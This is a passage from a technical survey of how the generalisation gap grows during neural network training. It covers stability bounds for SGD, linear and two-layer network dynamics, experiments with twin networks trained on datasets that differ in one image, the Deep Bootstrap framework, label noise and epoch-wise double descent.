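The two gaps differ most when a model fits its training labels perfectly. Its predictions then equal the noisy labels, so its error on fresh labels for the same inputs and the gap are both 2σ². *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) points out that such a model can still approach the best possible error on new inputs, which is σ². The gap on new inputs can therefore approach σ², half the gap for fixed inputs.

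New inputs can produce a gap even without label noise, a case in which the formula for fixed inputs gives zero. Bordelon and Pehlevan extend their calculation to repeated passes over a fixed training set and obtain the training and test losses from a single recursion. In their 2021 test of a linear model on random features of MNIST images, the training error went towards zero while the test error levelled off at a value that depended on the number of training examples. The remaining error lies in directions that the training inputs do not span, where SGD cannot learn.

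### The time course of overfitting in large linear models

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calculate the gap on new inputs when the number of weights N is comparable to the number of examples n. The inputs and the true weights are random and Gaussian, and training uses full gradients and very small steps. Let s be the training time, which is proportional to the cumulative learning rate. If the true weights have variance v and training starts at zero, the test error is

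σ² + the average over directions of [v e^(−2λs) + (σ²/λ)(1 − e^(−λs))²]

with λ now the curvature of the summed loss in each of the N weight directions. The first term in the brackets is signal that the model has not yet learned, and the second is noise that it has memorised. On fixed inputs the noise in every direction counts equally. On new inputs it counts in proportion to 1/λ, because fitting noise in a direction where the training inputs barely vary takes a large weight, and new inputs may vary more there. The directions that the model learns last are therefore also the most harmful to overfit.

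How much overfitting occurs depends on how many small but non-zero curvatures the data have. With v = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the formulas give three quite different outcomes for long training:

| Examples per weight | Final training error | Final test error | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | no limit | no limit |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With half as many examples as weights, half of the directions have zero curvature. Gradient descent never changes the weights in these "frozen" directions, so they keep their initial error, which makes up 0.5 of the final 0.9, but they don't fit any noise. The other curvatures are all well above zero. When the numbers of examples and weights are equal, some curvatures are arbitrarily close to zero, and the model fits more and more noise as training continues. Its test error eventually grows like 0.66σ²√s. At s = 1,000 it is about 4.3,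 compared with 1.2 before training. In 2017 Advani and Saxe compared their theory with simulations of networks with 300 weights at all three ratios and found excellent agreement.

Each direction has its own best stopping time,

s = (1/λ) log(1 + λv/σ²)

which is the rule from the worked example in a different notation. Cleaner data justify longer training, though only logarithmically. No single stopping time suits all directions, and no learning-rate schedule can change this, because a schedule speeds up or slows down all directions together. The loss from this compromise is small. At the best common stopping time, the test error was within 3% of that of optimally tuned ridge regression, which no method can beat under these assumptions.

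Adding linear layers changes the speed of training but not this pattern. Advani and Saxe show that for small initial weights, nearly the whole effect of depth is to multiply the speed of learning in all directions by the same factor, much as an additional learning-rate schedule would. This factor is low at first, so a deep linear network starts on a plateau and then learns the directions in the usual order.

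### Separate time scales in two-layer networks

In a linear model, slow directions may contain useful signal, so the learning rate can be cut too early. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) describes a network that learns nearly all of the signal long before it overfits. The network has M hidden units, and its output is an average over them. The size of the initial output weights doesn't depend on M. The labels depend on a single hidden direction in the input, plus noise, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

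Training by gradient flow then has three stages. At times of order 1, the network learns the hidden direction, and training and test error fall together with a negligible gap. Between times of order 1 and order M, the training error falls slowly and the gap grows but remains small. At times of order M, the network overfits, with its training error going to zero and its test error rising. Its hidden units also become less aligned with the hidden direction, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning".

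The delay comes from the output weights. The network can fit the noise in all the labels only once the average size of these weights reaches order √M. In the first stage they change, but their size stays of order 1 at any width. Wider networks therefore overfit later when the ratio of examples to parameters stays the same. If the output weights start at order √M instead, the network skips some or all of the feature learning and generalises poorly.

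Only part of this picture has a proof. For bounded activation functions, Montanari and Urbani prove that with high probability the gap at time t is at most

C(a₀ + a₁t)²/√M

where C, a₀ and a₁ do not depend on M. The gap is therefore small at times well below M^(1/4). For 10,000 hidden units and ignoring constants, the proof covers times well below 10, while overfitting should begin around time 10,000. The longer time scale comes from a method of statistical physics that treats the network's errors as Gaussian. Its predictions closely matched simulations of real two-layer networks trained by SGD.

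Their analysis has no learning-rate schedule, but for a given network, time in gradient flow is proportional to the cumulative learning rate. If the learning rate were cut tenfold after the first stage, the network would therefore take ten times as many steps to approach overfitting. This would do little harm, because the network has already learned the useful direction. The same cut during the first stage would also delay learning. Ignoring SGD noise, stopping after the first stage would again do at least as well as cutting the learning rate then.

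### A high learning rate that lowers test error and raises training error

In all the models so far, the training error falls as the model learns. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, construct a linear regression problem in which a high constant learning rate makes it rise instead. Every training input contains the same signal coordinate, √γ, and a nuisance vector of squared length d that is orthogonal to every other example's nuisance vector. Every training label is exactly 1. In test inputs, the signal coordinate is random with variance γ, the d nuisance coordinates are random with variance 1, and the label is the signal coordinate divided by √γ.

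The main illustration has n = 100, γ = 100, d = 50,000 and η = 0.0002. The first step raises the model's prediction for the example it uses from 0 to 10, past the label of 1, because the model has stored that example's entire nuisance vector. The squared error on this example rises from 1 to 81. The other 99 examples have nuisance vectors orthogonal to the stored one, so only the shared signal changes their predictions, which move 2% of the way to their labels. A test input overlaps with the stored vector only by chance, which adds 0.002 to the squared error. After one step, the average squared error has risen from 1 to 1.76 on the training set and fallen from 1 to 0.96 on test inputs.

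This continues at every step of the epoch. At the end the training error is about 24 and the test error about 0.07, so the gap is about −24. Ranade and Sahai prove that any weighted sum of the training inputs with a low test error must have a high training error in this setting, so SGD is not the cause. For a test error of at most 0.07, the training error must be at least 11.

The high rate works only for a single epoch. Another step on an example that SGD has already used multiplies the error on that example by about −9, so further epochs at this rate quickly ruin the model. Training on repeated examples is stable only at rates below 0.00004. If the rate drops to 0.00001 after the first epoch and training continues, SGD converges to the only weighted sum of the training inputs that fits all the labels, because the weights are always such a sum. The training error is then zero, but the test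 error is 0.70, ten times as high as before the cut, and the gap is also larger.

The example is deliberately artificial, with training inputs that follow a different distribution from the test inputs. Ranade and Sahai report that the effect persists in a companion model where both come from the same Gaussian distribution. Even so, the effect requires the training error to rise above that of a model that always predicts zero, whereas image classifiers ordinarily finish training with a training error close to zero.

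## Experiments that replace one training image

Nobody can calculate how much one training image matters to a real image classifier, but it can be measured by training the same network twice, on datasets that differ in a single image. Hardt and colleagues did this in 2016 alongside their proofs. They removed one random example from the training set and called the remainder S. To make the second dataset, S′, they replaced a random element of S with the removed example. Both runs used the same random seed, so they started from the same weights and went through the data in the same order. They recorded how far apart the two networks were in each layer every 100 steps, and the training and test errors once per epoch.

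### The 2016 measurements

Their CIFAR-10 network had three convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer, which summarises neighbouring positions. They used no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation (random flips and crops that create new versions of each image), and they kept the learning rate constant throughout each run. The test error fell below 20%, which was far from the best of the time, but they cared more about simplicity than accuracy.

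Halving the learning rate roughly halved the gap at a given epoch, for both classification error and cross-entropy, in runs of up to 60 epochs. The parameter distance grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, although the theory for non-convex losses allows exponential growth when the learning rate is constant. The distance and the gap tended to rise together.

These runs compare constant learning rates, so they don't test decay. Halving the rate halves the cumulative learning rate at every epoch. If the gap grows in proportion to that total, as it does early in linear regression, it should be about half as large. But the slower network has also had less training. Cutting the rate at epoch 30 would affect a network that has already fitted many of its training images, so the gap might respond differently.

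On MNIST, Hardt and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, modelled on LeNet, an early digit classifier. It typically reached its best test error within five epochs and overfitted less than the CIFAR-10 network. When they replaced cross-entropy with squared error, the network converged just as well, and both the generalisation gap and the parameter distance were somewhat smaller.

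AlexNet performed poorly on ImageNet without augmentation, weight decay and dropout, so the researchers used all three there. In a separate comparison without augmentation, network size affected the gap much less than the learning rate did. This fits the stability bounds, which contain the learning rate but not the number of parameters. The researchers also tested a small recurrent language model and report that their main findings held "to varying degrees" across the four datasets.

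*Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (2021) repeated the distance measurements on a much simpler task, learning to rank positive examples above negative ones. It averaged the results over 25 repetitions at each of four learning rates, again keeping the rate constant within each run. The distance kept growing throughout training and was larger at higher rates.

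### Early and late replacement

Hardt and colleagues also ran two experiments with AlexNet, one using the replaced image at the start of every epoch and the other at the end. The distance grew considerably faster when the image came at the start. Both experiments used the image equally often, so the difference probably comes from the first epoch, when one pair of networks was trained on it almost immediately and the other pair first had nearly a full epoch of identical training.

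The burn-in argument also relies on the replaced image first appearing late, but for a different reason. By then, a 1/t schedule has made the learning rate small. Practical schedules usually keep the rate high for many epochs, so something other than decay must make a network less sensitive after its first epoch.

Two papers from 2025 measured this change in sensitivity directly. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with identical data, batches and augmentation, and changed the weights of one network once, at a chosen step. After training, they measured the loss barrier, the largest rise in training loss along the straight line between the two networks' weights. Changing a single weight at the start produced a large barrier. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training, and after the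 halfway point only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found a similar transition with a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. It came between steps 100 and 500 in a 20-layer ResNet and around step 2,500 in VGG-16, a convolutional network without shortcuts. With batches of 128, step 2,500 falls in the seventh epoch, so these networks became stable long before the first cut to the learning rate, which stayed at 0.1 until epoch 80. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, stability increased most sharply during warm-up, while the learning rate was still rising over the first 2% of training.

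When Kwok and colleagues made the warm-up ten times as long, which lowers the early learning rates, small changes had less effect. Making the batches four times as large also reduced their effect. This suggests that the learning rate affects how far twin networks separate mostly at the start of training, while the usual staircase and cosine schedules lower the rate mostly in the middle and at the end.

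An earlier experiment seems to give a conflicting result. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained 14-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, keeping all random choices identical across runs for some number of epochs and then letting them differ. Even when the runs were identical for the first 50 epochs, their final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start.

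Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end of training and measured the spread in accuracy, whereas the 2025 experiments disturbed a network once and looked at barriers. A replaced image falls somewhere between the two, since it is a small disturbance that returns every epoch. The results for a single disturbance may therefore understate how far late encounters with the image can separate twins.

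### Separation from rounding errors

In 2021, Summers and Dinneen also looked for the smallest change that would make two training runs produce different networks. They changed the last binary digit of one first-layer weight's initial value, a difference of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. After three epochs, or about 300 steps, one network had an accuracy of 41.3% and the other 30.9%. Both ended near 90%, but the networks still differed. Across 100 runs that differed only in such a change, pairs disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% when all the random choices differed, including the initial weights.

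In linear models, by contrast, the same one-digit change altered no test predictions, and the runs stayed close to each other throughout. The instability returned when a single hidden layer was added.

If changing the last digit of one weight has nearly the same effect as starting from new weights, replacing a training image probably has that effect too. The final distance between twins would then measure how unstable training is in general and carry little information about the image. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance followed nearly the same curve for every perturbation size they tried, so the smaller perturbations must have grown much faster at first.

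Hardt and colleagues found that the distance grew more slowly than linearly over 60 epochs, and Kwok and colleagues agree that it does not grow exponentially over the whole of training. But a short burst of very fast growth followed by slow growth would also look slower than linear over that period. The measurements therefore show that the exponential bound is far too high for long runs, but they don't rule out exponential growth in the first few hundred steps.

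A useful control would be to train twice on the same dataset, changing one digit of one weight in the second run, and compare the distance between the two networks with that between twins. Neither Hardt and colleagues nor the 2020 study described next included this control. Differences in GPU arithmetic can also separate runs that share a seed, but they probably don't explain the AlexNet result, because they would have acted from the first step whether the replaced image came early or late.

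### Stability with more training images

The stability bounds fall roughly as 1/n at a fixed number of steps. In the unpublished manuscript *On the Algorithmic Stability of SGD in Deep Learning*, Karp (2020) tested whether real networks become more stable at a similar rate. Karp trained 20-layer ResNets on subsets of 15,000 to 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each of eight subset sizes, Karp drew 40 subsets and made a copy of each with one image replaced by an image from the test set. Karp used no data augmentation and made the GPU arithmetic deterministic.

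The CIFAR-10 runs used the 2015 staircase schedule of He and colleagues, with the same batches of 128. The SVHN runs used a constant rate of 0.01 and batches of 32. All runs lasted 100,000 steps.

To measure stability, Karp took the largest difference in cross-entropy between the twins in each pair on any test image, then the largest of these values across the 40 pairs. The table shows how this figure and the largest gap in loss changed with n. The percentages are calculated from the fitted exponents.

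| Network and data | Gap in loss | Measured stability | Fall in gap from 15,000 to 50,000 images | Fall in measured stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, SVHN | n^−0.18 | n^−0.09 | 19% | 10% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, no momentum | n^−0.48 | no decrease | 44% | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, momentum 0.9 | n^−0.35 | n^−0.17 | 34% | 19% |

In all three cases, the gap shrank faster than the measured stability figure. The mismatch was greatest for CIFAR-10 without momentum, where more than tripling the data cut the gap by almost half but left the stability figure unchanged. Karp reports roughly consistent results for two further random seeds.

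Fixing the number of steps should have favoured stability. The CIFAR-10 runs made about 850 passes through the smallest subsets but only 256 through the full training set, so the swapped image came up far less often in the larger sets. With a fixed number of epochs, larger sets would have had more steps for the twin networks to separate.

Karp first checked the method on logistic regression, a linear classifier with a convex loss, trained to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9. Karp used 90 pairs at each training-set size n, from 800 to 12,800 images. The gap in loss, the measured stability and the parameter distance all fell slightly faster than 1/n, with exponents between −1.05 and −1.13. So the method can detect improving stability where theory predicts it, at least for a linear model.

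### What the largest difference can show

Uniform stability is a worst case over all possible datasets and examples, and an experiment can try only a few. For a given seed, the largest difference Karp found is therefore a lower limit on that worst case, and any valid upper bound for the same runs must be at least as high. The trend with n is less certain, because the true worst case could fall with n even though the measurements don't, if it is much further above the measured value at 15,000 images than at 50,000.

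The 40 pairs are also less varied than their number implies, because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images and at the largest size all 40 original training sets contain the same ones. Each exponent comes from a curve through eight points that span little more than a threefold range of n, and each point is the maximum of 40 results. With such data, an exponent of −0.09 is hard to tell from zero.

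Karp's measure also handles random seeds differently from the quantity in the theorem of Hardt and colleagues. Their definition averages the difference in loss over seeds before taking the worst case, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. Karp fixed the seed, aiming for a bound that holds for nearly every run. If a test image is hard and its loss depends mostly on chance, Karp's measure will be large even when the average over seeds is small.

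Cross-entropy makes the maximum especially sensitive to single images. Suppose one twin assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct class of a test image and the other assigns 0.00001. Their losses on that image differ by 11.4. If they agree on the other 9,999 images, their average test losses differ by only 0.001.

Deng, He and Su (2020), in *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability*, estimated how far the worst case can exceed the average. They studied only the last layer of an 18-layer ResNet whose earlier layers were already trained. Retraining that layer without each CIFAR-10 image in turn would have taken too much computing, so they used influence functions, which use the slope and curvature of the loss to approximate the effect of removing an example. The largest change in loss for any pair of training and test images was 3.05. For the most influential training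 image, the average change over test images was 0.02, about 150 times smaller. Removing a picture of a plane changed the loss on other planes about seven times as much as the loss on cats.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states that the expected gap equals a different average, called the average stability, and this identity is the basis of the stability argument. The average stability is the average change in loss on the replaced example itself, between a network that trained on it and one that did not. A maximum over thousands of other images can stay constant while this average shrinks, so Karp's results do not conflict with the identity. Karp's twins could provide a direct estimate of the average stability, since each swapped-in image came from the test set, but the manuscript reports only the maximum.

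Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, call uniform stability unsuitable as a target for statistical inference because it must hold for every possible dataset. They study a weaker property that can be investigated using a sample. It requires that removing one random training example rarely changes the prediction on a random new input by more than a set amount.

Even this takes a lot of data to confirm without assumptions about the algorithm or the data. Their simplest test divides the available examples into separate training sets, trains on each set with and without one example, and counts the large changes. To conclude with 95% confidence that large changes occur at most 5% of the time, the test needs at least 59 separate training sets with no large change in any of them. At 50,000 images per set, that is almost 3 million images.

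### Is parameter distance the mechanism?

Hardt and colleagues' proofs bound the gap by bounding the parameter distance. In their 2016 experiments, the gap and the distance rose together during training, and both were larger at higher learning rates. This correlation is weak evidence that distance causes the gap, because nearly any measure of how far a network has moved will rise with more steps and higher learning rates.

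Increasing the number of training images, n, is a more demanding test, because the gap should fall and the distance should fall with it. In Karp's networks, the distance did not fall fast enough to explain the smaller gap, and over some ranges of n it grew. Dividing the distance by the size of the weights removed most of the growth but left no clear decrease.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter found the same mismatch without using twins. They trained five-layer fully connected networks from the same initial weights on two independent samples of MNIST, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a set margin. As the training set size n grew, their final weights were further apart, while their test error fell as n^−0.43.

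Twins that are far apart can still lie in the same basin, a convex region of parameters with about the same loss. Karp took ten pairs from each experiment and measured the accuracy of networks along the straight line between the twins. On SVHN the accuracy did not drop along the line, so both twins lay in one basin. On CIFAR-10 it dipped slightly without momentum and substantially with it. The SVHN twins failed the stability test even though they shared a basin, so separate basins can't fully explain the failure. A basin may be wide enough to hold networks that behave very differently on a few images.

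Differences in the order of hidden units, which change the parameters but not the function, don't seem to explain the distances either. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as they could, and the barriers did not shrink. Better matching methods might shrink them, but the networks also differed in their internal responses to the same images. In language models they fine-tuned, distance and barrier height had little or no correlation.

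Measures based on what the networks compute look more promising. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) compared the test losses of paired networks, averaged over the course of training, using 45 pairs of perturbed CIFAR-10 datasets at each of several levels of label noise. In both VGG-16 and an 18-layer ResNet, noisier labels, which worsen generalisation, also made this average less stable. Uniform stability bounds, by contrast, can be the same for true and random labels. The experiment varied only the noise, so it didn't test whether the measure follows the gap from epoch to epoch or responds to a change in the learning rate.

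*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) derives a way to trace the effect of a replaced example on test predictions without using parameter distance. It splits the change in a prediction into two parts, both of which can in principle be calculated for a particular run. The first is the effect of the replaced example's gradient at the start of training. The second is a drift that builds up because the two networks then respond differently to the examples they share. Each example contributes only 1/n of the initial gradient, so the first part should be small for a large dataset. If rounding-sized differences between twins grow as they did in the 2021 and 2025 experiments, most of the change would be in the drift.

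## The gap along the training curves of image classifiers

The generalisation gap can grow because training error falls faster than test error, or because test error rises. In the first epoch the network sees each image for the first time, so the two errors usually fall together. In later epochs SGD reuses those images, and training error drops below test error. The CIFAR-10 curves that Hardt and colleagues published in 2016 plot only the difference between the errors, so they don't show whether test error rose.

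The gap can also shrink. It did so late in the 2017 run by Soudry and colleagues, because test error kept falling after training error had almost reached zero.

### Repeated images and fresh images

One way to separate the two causes is to compare a network with a copy that is never trained on the same image twice. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) trained each network both ways, once with 100 passes through 50,000 images and once with a single pass through 5 million. Both runs used the same number of steps, batches of 128, the same cosine learning-rate schedule and the same random crops and flips.

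CIFAR-10 is too small for the second run, so they built a synthetic substitute, CIFAR-5m. A diffusion model (an image generator) trained on CIFAR-10 produced 6 million images, and a classifier that was 98.5% accurate labelled them. They kept the images not used for training as a test set. The synthetic data is similar but not identical to CIFAR-10. A wide ResNet trained on 50,000 of the synthetic images classified 91.2% of the real CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 96.8% for one trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

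They compared the runs by soft-error, which is one minus the probability the network gives the correct class. They stopped both runs when the training error on the repeated images reached 1%, or after 100 epochs if it never did. After that point, the network with repeated images hardly changes, while the one with fresh images keeps improving.

At the stopping point, the two test soft-errors were very close for architectures ranging from fully connected networks to modern convolutional ones, and for starting learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. For 500 random convolutional architectures with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, the difference was often within 3%. In the same runs, the gap between training and test error could be large.

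Another experiment used real photographs, with the task of telling hunting dogs from birds. One run trained on 10,000 images for 120 epochs. The other trained on all 155,000 available images for just under eight epochs, so it only approximated training on fresh images because it repeated them. The two runs again ended with similar test errors.

Call the difference in test error between the two runs the bootstrap error, as they do. Then

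gap = (test error with fresh images − training error) + bootstrap error

If the bootstrap error is small, nearly the whole gap comes from training error falling below the curve for fresh images. Compared with training on fresh images, repeating images makes the network much better on those images and only slightly worse on new ones. Until training error fell to 1%, the gap in these experiments therefore grew mainly because training error fell faster than test error.

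### Is the gap the right quantity to study?

Nakkiran and colleagues argue against the usual approach of writing test error as training error plus the generalisation gap and studying the two parts separately. When a network fits its training set perfectly, its training error is zero and the gap equals the test error, so the split explains nothing. They add that most bounds on the gap are too loose to be informative for modern networks and don't predict which network will do better.

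"The Deep Bootstrap Framework" proposes writing a network's test error as the sum of the test error it would have after the same number of steps on fresh images and the bootstrap error, which is the difference made by reusing a limited set of images. If the bootstrap error is always small, networks that learn quickly from fresh images also generalise well from limited data. The paper illustrates this with a convolutional network of 6.6 million parameters and a fully connected network of 1.2 billion that can represent every function the first can. Both reach nearly zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network has a much lower test error. Its advantage is almost the same when both networks train on fresh images, so it doesn't come from how they memorise.

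In the extreme case, a network that memorises random labels has a very large generalisation gap but zero bootstrap error, because training on fresh data would not have lowered its test error.

The argument is a convincing warning against judging a learning-rate schedule by the gap alone. But the bootstrap error was small only in some settings. It was larger with fewer images and without augmentation, and it can be large when test error rises and falls during training. It was also large in a linear regression with 1,000 input variables, 20 examples and noiseless labels. When the researchers replaced those labels with their signs and used 100 examples, the bootstrap error stayed small while the gap grew.

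The stopping rule also excludes long training, where the curve for fresh images must eventually diverge from the curve for repeated images. A difference of 3 percentage points matters much more at a test error of 5% than at 40%. The synthetic images all come from a generator trained on 50,000 real ones, so five million of them may be less varied than five million photographs. That would make fresh and repeated images more alike.

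The gap is also more practical to measure, since anyone with a test set can do it, while few people have enough data for the run with fresh images. It also measures something different, namely how far performance on the training set overstates performance on new data.

### Predicting the gap from disagreement

In *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, Johnson and Zhang (2023) predict the gap from how much trained networks disagree on unlabelled images. They measure disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ.

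Inconsistency is the expected KL divergence between the predictions of two networks trained by the same procedure on the same data, but with different random choices such as initial weights and batch order. Instability is the expected KL divergence between the average predictions of many networks trained on one dataset and the average predictions of many networks trained on another, independently drawn dataset. It differs from uniform stability, which compares datasets that differ in a single example and considers the worst possible example.

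For a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that

expected gap ≤ 2γ √((inconsistency + instability) · I/n)

Here γ limits how fast the loss changes with the predicted probabilities, and I is the mutual information between the parameters and the training set. This form of the bound holds only if I is at most nγ² times the total disagreement. Nobody can estimate I well for a deep network, so the practical question is whether the measurable part of the bound is enough to predict the gap.

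In 2023, researchers trained eight networks on each of four separate sets of 4,000 images from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, for every combination of learning rate and training length. With a constant learning rate and a running average of the weights, disagreement among the networks and the generalisation gap rose and fell together. On both datasets, the gap sometimes peaked and then shrank as the training loss approached its lowest values, and disagreement fell with it.

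Without averaging, disagreement predicted the gap only among runs with the same learning rate. Of two procedures with the same gap, the one with the higher rate showed more disagreement, with higher inconsistency but about the same instability. At a constant rate, SGD keeps moving around a minimum, so the final weights depend on the last few batches, and a higher rate makes these movements larger. Networks can then disagree more without having a larger gap, as in linear regression, where SGD noise cancels out of the gap. Johnson and Zhang suggest that this noise also lowers I, in which case the bound would hold even though disagreement alone predicts the gap poorly.

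Averaging the weights or decaying the learning rate towards zero removes most of the final noise. With either method, disagreement predicted the gap on CIFAR-10 even across different architectures, batch sizes and schedules. Inconsistency alone predicted the gap almost as well, and measuring it requires only one training set.

They also tested inconsistency in ten combinations of dataset, network and training method. A straight-line prediction of the gap from inconsistency had an average error of 0.09 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is very poor. With one common measure of sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around the final weights, the error was 0.21 to 0.98. These comparisons varied the training objective rather than the learning rate or the number of steps, so they provide little evidence about how the gap grows during a run.

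### Test loss that rises while test error falls

In the Deep Bootstrap experiments, the test losses of the runs on repeated and fresh images diverged drastically even while their soft-errors stayed close. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a network trained to convergence on repeated images keeps increasing its weights, which brings its predictions closer to certainty on both training and test images. A network trained on fresh images keeps making mistakes on them, which generally prevents this growth.

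Soft-error hides the effect because, unlike cross-entropy, it can't exceed 1, so a few confident mistakes add little to it.

The gap in loss can thus have a different cause from the gap in error. Once the training loss is close to zero, it can barely fall further, so any substantial further growth of the loss gap must come from rising test loss.

### Wrong labels

Memorising wrong training labels can increase the gap without making a network worse on new images. Suppose 30% of the training labels are wrong and the network recognises every image correctly. Its training error, measured against the given labels, is 30%. If the test labels are wrong equally often, its test error is also 30% and the gap is zero. If the network then memorises the wrong labels without changing its predictions on new images, its training error falls to zero and the gap rises to 30 points. On a correctly labelled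 test set, the gap would also rise by 30 points, from −30 to zero.

Real networks roughly follow this order. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 after changing 30% of the labels. They used Adam with a very low learning rate of 0.00001 and tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. For the first 100 epochs, a seven-layer network learned only the correct labels. It then fitted the wrong ones as well, and test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. Test loss then fell again until training ended at epoch 100,000.

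Fitting the wrong labels does not always lead to a recovery. Over a million epochs, networks with three and five layers fitted them about as well as the seven-layer network, but their test loss never fell a second time. Looking for an explanation inside the networks, Kubo and colleagues found that, in the layers near the output, responses to mislabelled images of a class gradually separated from responses to correctly labelled ones. In the two deeper networks, correctly classified test images produced responses close to those for correctly labelled training images and well away from those for mislabelled ones. This separation may limit the damage from memorised labels, but it can't fully explain the recovery, because it was about as strong in the five-layer network, which did not recover, as in the seven-layer one.

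In 2022, *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* reported results for 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate of 0.01, with different shares of the labels corrupted. Test loss rose with the share of corrupted labels, but the gap between test and training loss was largest at intermediate levels. With half of the labels corrupted, the network could not fit its training set well, so training loss stayed high too.

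### A second fall in test error

In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again during training. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found it in 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with 20% label noise. It occurred only in sufficiently large networks. In medium-sized ones, test error fell and then rose, and in small ones it only fell. A five-layer convolutional network trained by SGD with inverse-square-root learning-rate decay also showed double descent, so this kind of decay does not prevent it.

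While test error rises, both causes of growth widen the gap. When test error falls for the second time, training error is already close to zero, so the gap shrinks too.

Their explanation uses "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no training error. More training raises this number. They conjecture that further training lowers test error when the number is well below or well above the size of the training set, and may raise test error when the two are close. Test error should then peak at about the time the network first fits its training set. The conjecture is loose, since they don't define "well above" precisely and chose 10% training error as the threshold for fitting by rule of thumb.

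*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) offers another explanation, in which test error is the sum of two U-shaped curves with minima at different epochs. Test error can then fall twice, whether or not the network has more parameters than it needs to fit the data.

Epochwise double descent depends heavily on label noise, and also on network width. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) averaged CIFAR-10 results over ten random seeds and found no double descent at any width when fewer than 2.5% of the labels were random. Double descent is therefore probably a minor factor in ordinary training on CIFAR-10, whose labels are mostly correct. Even with 20% noisy labels, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports it only in convolutional networks above a certain width, and narrower ones did not recover within 4,000 epochs.

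The learning rate can determine whether test error falls a second time. *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022) studied networks whose output doesn't change when all their weights are scaled by the same factor. Their effective learning rate depends on the size of a step relative to the size of the weights. As this rate increased, double descent at first became more distinct, but above a threshold the second fall disappeared and test error stayed at its peak. In this setting, a lower rate leads to a better network if training lasts long enough.

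Test loss can also fall a second time. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) reported this in networks trained with "flooding", a method that keeps the training loss from falling below a chosen level. Kubo and colleagues have since found a second fall without flooding.

### Memorisation time and the size of the training set

A larger training set may delay the growth of the gap as well as reduce its size. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on 128 to 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces. A model with 4 million parameters produced good images after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. With n training images, it began to reproduce them after about 300n steps, or 1.2 million steps for 4,000 images. Training and test loss separated somewhat earlier, also after a number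 of steps proportional to n.

Repetition of the images can't explain why memorisation starts later when the training set size n is larger. With batches of 512, each image has come up about 154,000 times after 300n steps, regardless of n, so the rule could have meant only that memorisation starts after a fixed number of epochs. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the whole training set at every step. Every image then comes up once per step for any n, yet the time to memorisation still grew in proportion to n.

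They derive the same behaviour in a simpler model that trains only the last layer of a two-layer network. As in linear regression, the model learns directions with low curvature slowly. The directions that carry the general structure of the data have curvatures that don't depend on n, but those that let the model memorise individual examples have curvatures of order 1/n. Learning these therefore takes a cumulative learning rate proportional to n.

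The stability bound for convex losses, (2L²/n) Σηₜ, scales the same way, because it reaches any given value at a cumulative learning rate proportional to n. The Deep Bootstrap experiments found a similar trend in classifiers. Networks trained on more images took longer to reach a training error of 1%, and until then their test error stayed closer to that of networks trained on fresh images.

The factor of 300 does not apply to classifiers. For 50,000 images it would put memorisation at 15 million steps, or about 38,000 epochs with batches of 128, but classifiers commonly fit CIFAR-10 within a few hundred epochs. A diffusion model has a harder task, since it must remove new random noise from an image each time it trains on that image, while a classifier only outputs one of ten labels. Bonnaire and colleagues did not test classifiers, so it remains a hypothesis that the number of steps a classifier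 takes to memorise its training set is exactly proportional to n.

### Growth laws

Nobody appears to have established a law for the gap's growth, such as log T or a power of T, by fitting measurements from image classifiers. *Studying Generalization Through Data Averaging* (2022) looks for simple patterns in the training curves of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, but the power laws it cites relate test performance to the number of training examples, not the number of steps.

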